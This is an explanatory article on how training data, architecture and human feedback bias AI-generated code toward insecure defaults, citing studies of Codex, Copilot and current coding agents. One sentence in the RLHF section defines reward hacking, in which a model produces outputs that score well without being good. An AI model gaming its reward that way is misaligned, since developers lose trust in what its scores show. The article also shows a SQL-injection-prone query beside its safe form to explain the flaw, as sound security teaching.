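# Bias in AI-generated code: how model design, training data and human feedback shape it

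## How code models are made and where bias can enter

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Some code models specialize in code, while others are general-purpose. Programmers use them through tools such as GitHub Copilot, which began by completing code as the programmer typed, or Claude Code, which works from a command line. Many of these tools now act as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps.

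Bias in AI-generated code is a systematic tendency in a model's output that the task does not justify. It can affect a program's security, the tools it uses, or how it treats people. The bias may come from the model's design and training procedure, its training data, or the judgements of the people who compared its outputs. Telling these sources apart requires some knowledge of how a code model works.

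### From public code to a finished function

Suppose a programmer types "write a function that stores a user's password". The request leaves almost everything open, including the programming language, the database and how to store the password. Security practice is fairly settled on how to store it. A program should keep only a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can easily turn back into the original, and should compute it with an algorithm slow enough to hinder mass guessing. Some public code instead uses MD5, a fast and outdated hash, or keeps the password as plain text. A model's default is what it writes when a request leaves a choice open, and its default for passwords takes shape long before anybody types the request.

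A code model first learns to predict what comes next from a training corpus of text and code. To build Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered GitHub Copilot, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gathered 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They dropped files that looked machine-written, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of these filters tested whether the code was safe. Newer corpora are larger and better maintained. The Stack v2, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) treats as the industry standard, covers more than 600 programming languages, and developers can have their code removed from it. People who build these corpora also remove duplicates, since a snippet pasted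 into a thousand projects would otherwise count a thousand times. In CodeParrot, a Python-only corpus, this step removed nearly 70% of the raw data.

A small program called a tokeniser then splits the corpus into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often fragments of words. Codex reused the tokeniser from GPT-3, an earlier general model. It suited English prose but used more tokens than necessary for the indentation in code. Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

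Next the model works through the corpus, predicting each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the actual token at position t, θ denotes the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is small when that probability is high.

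Suppose the same lines of code come before the choice of a hash algorithm in a hundred places in the corpus, and the code then uses MD5 in seventy of them and a slow, safe algorithm in thirty. A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point, the lowest possible. A model that gave the safe algorithm a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of 2.11. Training on this loss therefore pulls a model towards the habits of its corpus, good or bad, in proportion to how common they are.

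After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, using the same loss, on examples that pair a request with a good answer. People or other models can write these answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate 1.2 million reasoning traces to prepare Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano for programming contests. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. When one model generates training examples for another, the second model can pick up the first one's biases.

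After fine-tuning comes human preference feedback, which engineers know as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Annotators see two answers to one request and choose the better. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

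If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. If 73% of annotators chose a six-line password function that uses MD5 over a longer, safer one, the reward model would learn to score the short function one point higher. The score would not show whether they liked the function's brevity or missed its security flaw.

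Developers then train the code model to write answers that score highly, while limiting how much it changes. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the standard objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, in practice the model as it was before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It guards against reward hacking, in which a model produces outputs that score well without being good. It also preserves the model's command of language, as *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) explains.

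The penalty for moving away from the starting model matters for bias because it helps preserve that model's habits. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution to the trade-off between reward and penalty, which is to multiply each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, the model writes MD5 70% of the time; suppose the penalty's strength is one. If the safe version scores a point higher, its share rises from 30% to 54%, so MD5 still appears in nearly half the answers. If the MD5 version scores a point higher, the safe version's share drops to 14%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

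Code can also be tested automatically, which costs less than asking people to judge it. A unit test checks that code returns the expected result for a given input, and developers can use the outcome as the reward. At each step of the contest training, the Nemotron model wrote 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. The system compiled and ran all 1,024 programs and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Training then made the successful attempts more probable. Developers of general models mix the two kinds of reward. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes preferring objective checks where a task has them and using a learned reward model for the rest.

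A test of the password function might store a password, then check that the right password opens the account and a wrong one does not. The MD5 and plain-text versions both pass. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, points out that vulnerable code can compile and run correctly. A reward for passing tests therefore does not directly favor the safe function over the unsafe ones.

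When a programmer submits a request, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, and the process repeats until the function is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token.

### What counts as a bias

The philosopher J. Anthony Blair describes bias as a slant that departs from impartiality and is not always an error. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) starts from that description, and its taxonomy ranges from demographic stereotypes to favouring particular vendors. The definition at the head of this section is narrower because it counts a slant as bias only when the task does not justify it.

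Bias is systematic, unlike random error. If a hundred requests for the password function produce bugs in a hundred different places, the model is unreliable, but if sixty of the functions use MD5, it is biased. A systematic preference is not a bias when the task justifies it. For example, a model that always chose a slow hash for passwords should not be corrected. Similarly, a program that calculates when someone can draw a pension has to use the person's age.

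Lack of skill is hard to distinguish from bias because both can produce the same insecure function. One useful check is to ask the model again, this time explicitly for a secure version. If it then writes a good one, it had the ability but didn't use it by default. Skill and bias can also overlap. A model that has seen far more Python than any rarer language may write better Python, in which case its preference for Python partly reflects that skill.

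The documented cases fall into three kinds. An insecure default is a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) that appears in a program although nobody asked for it. A technology preference is the repeated choice of one language, library or company's service when others would work as well. Unequal treatment occurs when a program wrongly bases an outcome on a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age.

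All of these biases depend on what requests leave out, and real requests leave out a lot. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built a test set from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task description in that set is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. A benchmark that spells out every requirement leaves the model few choices to make by default, so it may miss biases that would appear in ordinary use.

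### Three points of entry

Architecture and optimisation cover the design of the network, the tokeniser, the loss and the rules for updating parameters during training. These can bias a model even when its data are balanced. The reinforcement-learning stage of Composer 2, Cursor's coding agent, provides two examples. The engineers started from GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, and removed a term that biased the length of answers. They also left out a step that divides the gap between each attempt's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group. When every attempt is equally correct, the spread is tiny and the division inflates trivial differences in behaviour. For example, if sixteen password functions all passed their tests and differed only in a small bonus for style, the division would turn that bonus into a strong training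 signal. Neither effect concerned security or fairness, but both could arise without flawed data or prejudiced annotators.

The training corpus is the most studied point of entry for bias. Among defects of a corpus as a whole, He and colleagues found that uneven coverage was the most common subject, with 29 papers. Languages such as Java and Python take up far larger shares than niche ones, and uncommon interfaces get little coverage compared with popular ones. Individual files can also be defective. One audit in their review found 19,944 files in a corpus with known vulnerabilities that newer versions of those files had fixed. Fine-tuning examples mostly belong in this category because the model learns from them through the same loss, although somebody has to write or select them.

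Human feedback brings in annotators' tastes and oversights, which the reward model then simplifies. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a teaching text on the method, a single score cannot capture how people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions. The model's developers add their own preferences too. Cursor gave Composer 2 extra rewards for coding style and communication. It also watched for odd habits during training and added further rewards when some appeared, such as when the model left long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

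### Tracing a bias to its source

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to tracing a bias to its source. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly survey of the industry, lists training data among the subjects on which developers of large models are least open. He et al. observe that outputs can't be reliably traced to their sources when the origins of the data are undisclosed, and that few studies vary one property of a data set while holding the model and its settings constant. Several companies may also have contributed to one product. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an existing model with about a trillion parameters. It continued pre-training on a mixture that was mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly, and then applied reinforcement learning. A bias in Composer 2 could therefore come from Kimi K2.5 or from Cursor's further training.

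The stages also affect one another, a problem that full disclosure would not solve. Christian and colleagues studied reward models that developers had built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In one pair, the same developer had used the same preference data for both. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on each base with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. A bias that appears after human feedback therefore need not come from the humans, because the reward model that stands in for them is itself built on a pre-trained model. The prompts in the study were unrelated to programming, so the size of any such effect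 on code is unknown.

The easiest way to look for the source of a bias is to check whether a pattern in the model's output is also common in its training corpus. A match shows only that the corpus could have supplied the pattern, and researchers often have to use public code as a stand-in for a corpus they cannot see. The absence of a match is sometimes more informative. He and colleagues cite a finding that the comments Codex wrote showed biases like those of GPT-3, the general model from which it started, while the GitHub comments used to tune it did not show the same associations. This suggests that the biases came from the general text GPT-3 had learned from rather than from the code.

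Researchers get better evidence when they change one stage, keep the rest fixed and compare the results. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) took 113,811 Python functions and removed the 6,965 (about 6%) that an automatic security checker had flagged. They trained one model on the full set and another, with the same design and settings, on the filtered set. When asked for code to look up a user in a database, the full-set model inserted the username directly into the query, a flaw known as SQL injection, while the filtered-set model used placeholders, the safe form.

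The experiment's design is sound, but its evidence is thin. It used only five test requests, most of the outputs were broken, and the better of the two database functions still needed repair before it could run. Both models also started from CodeT5, which had already been trained on other code, so the filter changed only the last part of their training data. Larger experiments can also find modest effects. He and colleagues report one comparison in which removing examples with syntax errors from the training data lowered the share of invalid programs from 7.13% to 6.68%, so those examples do not explain most of the invalid programs.

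Researchers can also test a model before and after a training stage, which is persuasive but can mislead, as an experiment outside programming shows. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured human-like reasoning errors on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. One was judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this error, fine-tuning on instructions moved the models T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. A researcher who tested only T5 would have blamed the instruction data for the bias.

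Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data. They repeated every run with three random seeds to avoid mistaking chance variation for bias. Across 32 biases, models with the same pre-trained base resembled one another more than models tuned on the same instruction data. They concluded that most of these biases originate in pre-training and that fine-tuning modifies them.

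Even this experiment does not separate the effects of model design from those of training data. T5 and OLMo differ in both, so a trait that follows the base model could come from either. Separating them would mean training the same design from scratch on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues judged too expensive. Their experiment was possible because both models have public weights, data and training recipes. Outsiders cannot repeat it on a commercial code model whose base version and tuning data are private.

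## Codex and later agents: repeating the flaws in the code they are shown

Codex, a 2021 model, is easier to analyse than a current coding agent because OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token. No annotators compared its answers, so human feedback cannot explain its biases. Chen and colleagues found a systematic bias in Codex, which wrote worse code when the code already in its prompt contained mistakes.

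### The buggy-prompt experiment

The experiment used 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that each come with a description, a correct solution and unit tests. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a second solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. Code like this often runs without an error but gives the wrong answer.

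In two conditions, the prompt placed three solved problems before a new, unsolved one. The three solutions were correct in one condition and contained the bugs in the other. A third condition had no solved problems. The new problem never appeared among the examples, so Codex had no buggy answer to copy.

Codex solved fewer of the new problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues plot the pass rates but don't give exact figures. In some prompts they added a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs, but this helped only a little.

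Chen and colleagues argued that a lack of skill did not explain the model's poorer results after buggy examples, since the same model did better on the same problems after correct ones. Another possible explanation is that the bugs were so unusual that they made the model's output worse. The researchers thought this unlikely because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs, but they relied on what they expected the corpus to contain rather than on a count.

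In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four smaller models had to finish functions whose opening lines already contained a potential bug. Their success rates on problems adapted from HumanEval fell from 41.1–54.9% with sound opening lines to 0.5–3.1% with flawed ones. With no opening lines, they succeeded on 3.9–9.3%, so a flawed start was worse than none. However, this test is harder than avoiding imitation of a flaw in someone else's function, because the models had to work around a flaw in the function they were writing.

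Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested Codex on real mistakes from a public collection of Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing a single statement, for example by calling a different method. They gave Codex the code before each of 16,899 bugs and compared its continuation with both the bug and the fix. The larger of two Codex models reproduced the bug 4,452 times, about twice as often as the fix (2,267 times). The other 10,180 continuations matched neither, and about 90% of those the researchers checked by hand were wrong in some other way.

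The collection includes only places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so this ratio does not mean that two thirds of the code Codex wrote was buggy. It also measures something different from OpenAI's experiment, because nobody had planted flaws in the prompts. Model size had the opposite effect from the one OpenAI found. In CodeGen, another family of code models, the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the largest. A larger model can be better at producing the correct line and also more responsive to signs of carelessness in the surrounding code.

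The surrounding text also mattered in this study. When Jesse and colleagues inserted one-line comments describing the code, the larger Codex model's ratio fell from 1.96 to 1.03. Another program had generated these comments from the corrected code, so they contained hints. But comments generated from the buggy code also lowered the ratio, to 1.56.

### Why a model matches its context

Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of code, whether or not that code is good. Suppose half the files in a corpus come from careful programmers, whose functions are sound 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, whose functions are sound 30% of the time. Before seeing any code in a file, a good predictor gives the next function a 60% chance of being sound. If the three functions above it are all flawed, the file almost certainly has a careless author, and the chance falls to 30%. If all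 three are sound, the chance rises to 88%. A model that always predicted 60% would have a higher loss than one that used this context, so training pushes models to match the quality of the code they have just read.

Chen and colleagues wrote that Codex is better understood as continuing its prompt than as trying to help the user. They expected that if the prompt contained confused or insecure code, or code that reflected social stereotypes, Codex would produce more of the same.

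The network's design makes one form of matching especially easy. Codex and nearly all later code models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that pass information forward from relevant earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of heads that together copy a pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the pair raises the probability of B when A appears again.

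Suppose a file already contains "hashlib.md5", a call to the MD5 hash, and the model has just written "hashlib." again. The first head, in an earlier layer, has marked the existing "md5" as following "hashlib.". The second head, called an induction head, searches for a token with that mark, finds "md5" and makes it more likely to come next. This happens whether or not MD5 is safe. Induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the model need not have seen the pattern in training.

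Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early on, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing these heads from small attention-only models at test time eliminated almost all of that ability. The evidence for large models is only correlational.

The copying can also cause errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once induction heads had formed.

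Literal copying cannot explain the Codex result, because the bugs were in solutions to other problems. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier text only resembles the current text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this looser kind of copying in models that reason before they answer. They gave models a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and asked for a new one. The new solutions resembled the draft's sequence of operations more closely than solutions written from scratch did. Cheng and colleagues mention attention as a possible cause but did not test it.

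Chen and colleagues warned that the problem would probably persist or worsen as models grew. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) partly supports this. Models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, and the effect grew with size among models that do not reason before answering. The strongest reasoning models have done better. When Cheng and colleagues gave models a wrong draft on a set of hard contest problems, GPT-5's score fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. On a test of reasoning about code, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 61.3% to 42.4%. The models had been told to check each draft first, and even labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect.

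### How sampling enlarges a lean

The temperature setting changes a model's probabilities before the software draws a token:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the model's probability for token i, T is the temperature and q_i is the probability the software uses. When T is 1, q_i equals p_i. Lower temperatures exaggerate any differences between the probabilities of different tokens.

Suppose the next token decides between a flawed continuation and a sound one, and the model gives the flawed one 60%.

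| Temperature | Flawed continuations | Sound continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Always the top choice | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature also favours sound code when the model gives it the higher probability. At a temperature of 0.2, a model that gives the flawed option a 40% probability will write it only 12% of the time. If careless code in the prompt raises that probability moderately, to 60%, the model will write the flawed option 88% of the time.

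Low temperatures are common because they can improve a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt, and 0.8 was best when the model had a hundred attempts and only one had to succeed. They ran the buggy-prompt experiment at 0.2, so the low temperature may have widened the gap they measured. Temperature also affects how much a model varies its choice of libraries, which falls under technology preferences.

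### What the tokeniser adds

The way a tokeniser splits code can also change a model's output. Python and Java usually ignore a space between a full stop and the name that follows it, but the space may change how a tokeniser splits that name. In one example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), the tokeniser split ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", and the model translated the program wrongly. With a space after the full stop, "factorial" became a single token and the translation was correct.

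Li and colleagues tested nine models on fixing, summarising and translating code. They applied 24 rules that changed only spacing or the style of names, such as writing "sorted_lst" for "sortedLst", and used each model's most likely token at every step to rule out random variation. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switched between a correct and an incorrect answer in 6.09% of the cases where the tokens changed. Larger models usually switched less often.

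Many of these switches cancel out. No rule changed the nine models' average accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points, and some raised it slightly, so most of the effect looks like instability rather than bias in the sense used here. The clearest exception was Llama-8B, whose accuracy on Java fell from 43.2% to 34.9% when the researchers put spaces around operators.

Even that drop may not be due to the tokeniser alone. The altered spacing is rare in public code. In Java files on GitHub, an empty pair of brackets with a space inside is about 700 times less common than one without. A model may make errors because the tokens split a name badly or because its training data contained little code laid out that way. Li and colleagues found some support for both explanations. Answers changed more often when a rule altered how names were split, and some of the rarest spellings caused the most trouble.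 The tokeniser also depends on a corpus, since its vocabulary is built from frequent character sequences.

### Precedent in current agents

Current coding agents read far more context than Codex did because they open project files themselves. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much existing code affects what agents write. The study ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI, a command-line tool that shares its name with the 2021 model.

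The researchers built a small web service for managing tasks and asked each agent to add a function that looks up one task. They chose six details that programmers can handle in either of two acceptable ways, such as making a task's identifier a number or text. Hidden tests accepted both versions, so the agent's choice did not affect whether it passed.

They first removed all the comparable functions from the project to find out what the agents did by default. All four agents preferred the same option for each of the six details, choosing it in 359 of 360 runs. This was generally the most direct option, such as returning the identifier as the number already in the database. The researchers then restored six functions, rewritten to use the opposite option, and the agents followed that code in 359 of 360 runs.

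This near-total reversal was partly due to the second-stage instructions, which told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the detail in question. Zhu and colleagues also ran a similar comparison in four established open-source projects, where the agents received no guidance about which option to choose. The agents matched nearby code in all 945 classifiable, working solutions that involved error handling, and in 355 of 417 (85%) that involved the layout of responses.

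Some code in a project influenced agents more than other code. Agents adopted the less usual option in 347 of 360 runs when three files dealing with tasks used it, but in only 13 when the three files dealt with projects, a parallel part of the same service. The position of examples could matter more than their number. In one comparison, moving two examples between files changed GPT-6 Sol's adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15.

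Following precedent is usually right in cases like these. If one part of a service returns identifiers as numbers and another returns them as text, programs that use the service may break. The existing code is good evidence of what the project needs, so the task justifies following it, and doing so is not a bias. Following precedent becomes a fault when it conflicts with the user's request or when the existing code is defective, as with an older function that stores passwords with MD5.

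Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested the second kind of fault by giving agents the same task in projects that differed only in whether related code was secure. Their first set had 96 tasks, each asking for a new web application in a repository that already held unrelated ones. The share of applications that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4% lower when the existing applications were insecure than when there were none. The second set had 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, where agents filled in a missing section that affected memory safety. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure.

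The difference between the two sets fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that similar code in the same project is a much stronger precedent than unrelated applications. Sun and colleagues found that insecure neighbours had little effect when their type of vulnerability could not occur in the new application. Codex appeared to match the general quality of the code it was shown, but today's agents seem mainly to reuse particular patterns.

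When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of these flaws. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here the controlled comparison supports it.

Instructions help most when they are specific. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a written rule that named the desired option and gave it priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. A code example of that option succeeded in 38, and no runs succeeded without guidance. General warnings to be careful about security or existing code made agents copy vulnerabilities less often but did not stop them, much as Codex gained little from being asked for correct code. However, users can write a specific rule only for a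 flaw they already know about.

### Whether copying comes from the training data

A model learns to copy because the files in its corpus are consistent, which is a strong objection to blaming architecture and optimisation for this behaviour. In the example of careful and careless programmers, the three earlier functions are informative only because programmers keep their habits. If sound and flawed functions were mixed at random, training would not reward a model for matching them. Two of the remedies that Chen and colleagues proposed also concern data: removing buggy code from the corpus, or labelling code by quality so that users can ask the model for the best.

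The experiments on induction heads show the limits of this objection. Ordinary one-layer transformers never formed the heads, while deeper ones did. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design slightly so that each head could use information about the previous token as well as the current one when it searches. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability they had lacked. The heads also appeared in the same way when the researchers trained some small models on a different data set. Architecture therefore determines whether this kind of copying is possible, and training on almost any ordinary text rewards it. The training set-up also has some influence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the heads emerge more slowly when the training passages are longer.

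Induction heads can copy even random tokens, so removing flawed code from the training data would probably not stop a model from repeating a flaw in its prompt. Cleaner data could still make the model less likely to repeat the flaw, by making code without the flaw more probable.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a related effect, in which errors early in an answer lead to more errors later. It makes the bolder claim that this effect comes from generating text one token at a time, not from training. Its experiments kept the model's parameters fixed, so they can show that earlier errors cause later ones, but not how the model came to respond to errors that way.

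Other evidence suggests that the flaws come from the training corpus. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to 546 known Java bugs. On average, buggy completions were about as common as correct ones. GPT-4o produced 184 buggy completions, of which 152 were identical to the historical bug. Guo and colleagues take such matches as a sign that models have memorised buggy code.

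Yet one of their examples has another possible explanation. The original programmer needed to process two shapes, p1 and p2, but wrote p1 in the line meant for p2. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorised the line, or it may have repeated the pattern of the line for the first shape, as the programmer probably had. Either process can reproduce an old bug exactly, so an exact match doesn't show which one occurred.

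A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would train one design on two versions of a corpus, one with the functions in their original files and the other with the same functions shuffled between files. If the model trained on the shuffled version copied flaws from its prompts much less, the consistency of the files would be the main cause. For now, the evidence supports a joint explanation, in which the architecture makes copying possible and the training loss rewards it because real files are consistent. Neither the architecture nor the loss can be the source of the particular flaw. In Sun and colleagues' experiments only the repository changed, so the additional vulnerabilities came from the code the agents were given.

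## Copilot and later assistants: insecure code by default

Insecure code in a project makes a model more likely to write insecure code, but models also write it when the prompt contains no flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically. That August, two months after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, they gave it unfinished programs without flaws and checked the code it added for vulnerabilities.

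### The original study and its replication

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. Pearce and colleagues could test 18 of them. For each, they prepared three short programs in Python or C with a gap for Copilot to fill, chosen so that an obvious completion might contain the weakness. They requested up to 25 completions per gap and discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile. They then ran CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known insecure patterns, and manually inspected the programs that it could not assess. They checked each program only for the weakness it was meant to expose, and did not test whether it worked correctly.

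Of the 1,084 remaining programs, 477 (44%) contained the weakness. The share was 50% in C and 38% in Python. Copilot's top suggestion, its default choice, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. The researchers also tested 17 variations on a database task and 18 tasks in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Across all 89 scenarios, about 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

Mistakes were easy to make in every scenario, so the 40% figure does not show how much of Copilot's everyday output was insecure. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a lower figure from real projects, at least for JavaScript. Fu and colleagues studied Copilot code in GitHub projects and found security problems in 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets.

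Password hashing was among Copilot's worst tasks. In two scenarios that asked for a page to register users and hash their passwords, 35 of 40 programs were vulnerable. Copilot often used MD5 or a single round of the newer SHA-256, both too fast to protect passwords. It could evidently write the safe version, but it needed existing code that pointed to a suitable hash. In a third scenario, where the program already imported bcrypt, a slow hash meant for passwords, only 5 of 21 completions were vulnerable.

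*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 29 Python scenarios with a newer Copilot and reported that the share of vulnerable completions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. Passwords and keys written directly into the program fell from 23 of 65 completions in the original study to none of 47 in the replication, but unsafe loading of data from outside the program rose from 20 of 68 completions to 35 of 57.

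Part of the overall improvement may come from a looser standard. In the password scenarios, Pearce and colleagues counted a weak hash as a vulnerability, whereas Majdinasab and colleagues ignored the strength of the hash. In one of those scenarios, the number judged vulnerable fell from 18 of 20 to none of 10, which would have happened even if the newer Copilot still used MD5. The two teams also removed duplicates in different ways, which changes the percentages even if Copilot's behavior stays the same.

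### Two ways to query a database

SQL injection shows how small the difference between an insecure default and a secure one can be. Both of these Python fragments look up a user by name:

```python
# Joined strings: insecure
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Parameterised query: secure
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

In the insecure fragment, the program pastes the name into the command, so the database receives a single piece of text and cannot reliably distinguish the programmer's part from the visitor's. The parameterised query sends the name separately, so the database always treats it as data. Both fragments return the same result for an ordinary name, so a unit test that looks up "Maria" passes either way.

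Older public code often builds database queries by joining strings. Beginners learn to join strings early, tutorials used the method because it is easy to read, and the code works when its author tries it. PHP's original interface to the MySQL database had no parameterised queries. Public code also stays online after security advice changes, so a training corpus can include an abandoned project from 2009 alongside code written last year.

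Pearce and colleagues varied the prompt for a database task to see what affects whether Copilot writes secure code. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable to SQL injection. When they added another database function that was safe from injection, none of 18 completions were vulnerable. When the added function was itself vulnerable, 17 of 18 completions were too. No other change to the prompt had nearly as large an effect, which fits Codex's copying behaviour.

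The share of vulnerable completions also varied with smaller changes to the prompt. It was 4 out of 25 when the file named a well-known Python developer as its author, 11 out of 24 when it named Pearce, and 13 out of 23 when words throughout the file were misspelled. With about 25 completions per prompt, chance could account for several of these differences. Even so, a programmer has no reason to expect that rewording a comment will change how secure the code is.

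### Results in 2026

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has run the longest series of comparable tests. For Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, researchers took functions in Python, Java, JavaScript and C#, removed part of each one and left a comment describing what the missing part should do. The 80 tasks covered four weaknesses, with 20 tasks for each:

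- SQL injection
- weak encryption methods
- cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays outside text without making it harmless first
- log injection, in which a program writes outside text unfiltered into its own activity records

The prompts did not mention security. They also left out the rest of the application, so they often did not show whether a variable held text from an outside user or a value the program had produced itself. The researchers checked that each answer compiled and then ran Veracode's own scanner on it. They did not test whether the code worked, but a manual check of a small sample found few answers that were secure only because they failed to do the task.

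The eleven newest models passed the security check on an average of 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. Nearly all their code compiled. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%.

The 18 models in Veracode's October update scored 62% on average, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode (2026) presented this as a record, up from 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% on the 80-task test in Veracode (2025). The best score has therefore risen by one point in a year, while the average has risen more. The averages cover different sets of models, so the rise does not show that any given model improved.

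In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), the blogger Jeroen Vonk compared the July and October results for each weakness:

| Weakness | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk noticed that the four October figures average 50.4%, well below the headline 62%, and could not explain the difference. The July report has the same gap. Its averages for small, medium and large models all lie between 51% and 53%, so no mix of them can produce the headline 56%, but the eleven newest models average 56.3%. The most likely explanation is that the headline figure covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns include older models from earlier rounds.

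If so, the table understates what current models can do. GPT-5.5 passed about 54 of the 80 tasks in July. Even if it passed all 40 tasks on SQL injection and encryption, it must have passed about 14 of the 40 (36%) on cross-site scripting and log injection. If the October test used the same tasks, a model scoring 73% must have passed at least 46% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection. These two weaknesses are still much harder for models than the other two, but the best models score well above the 12% to 18% in the table.

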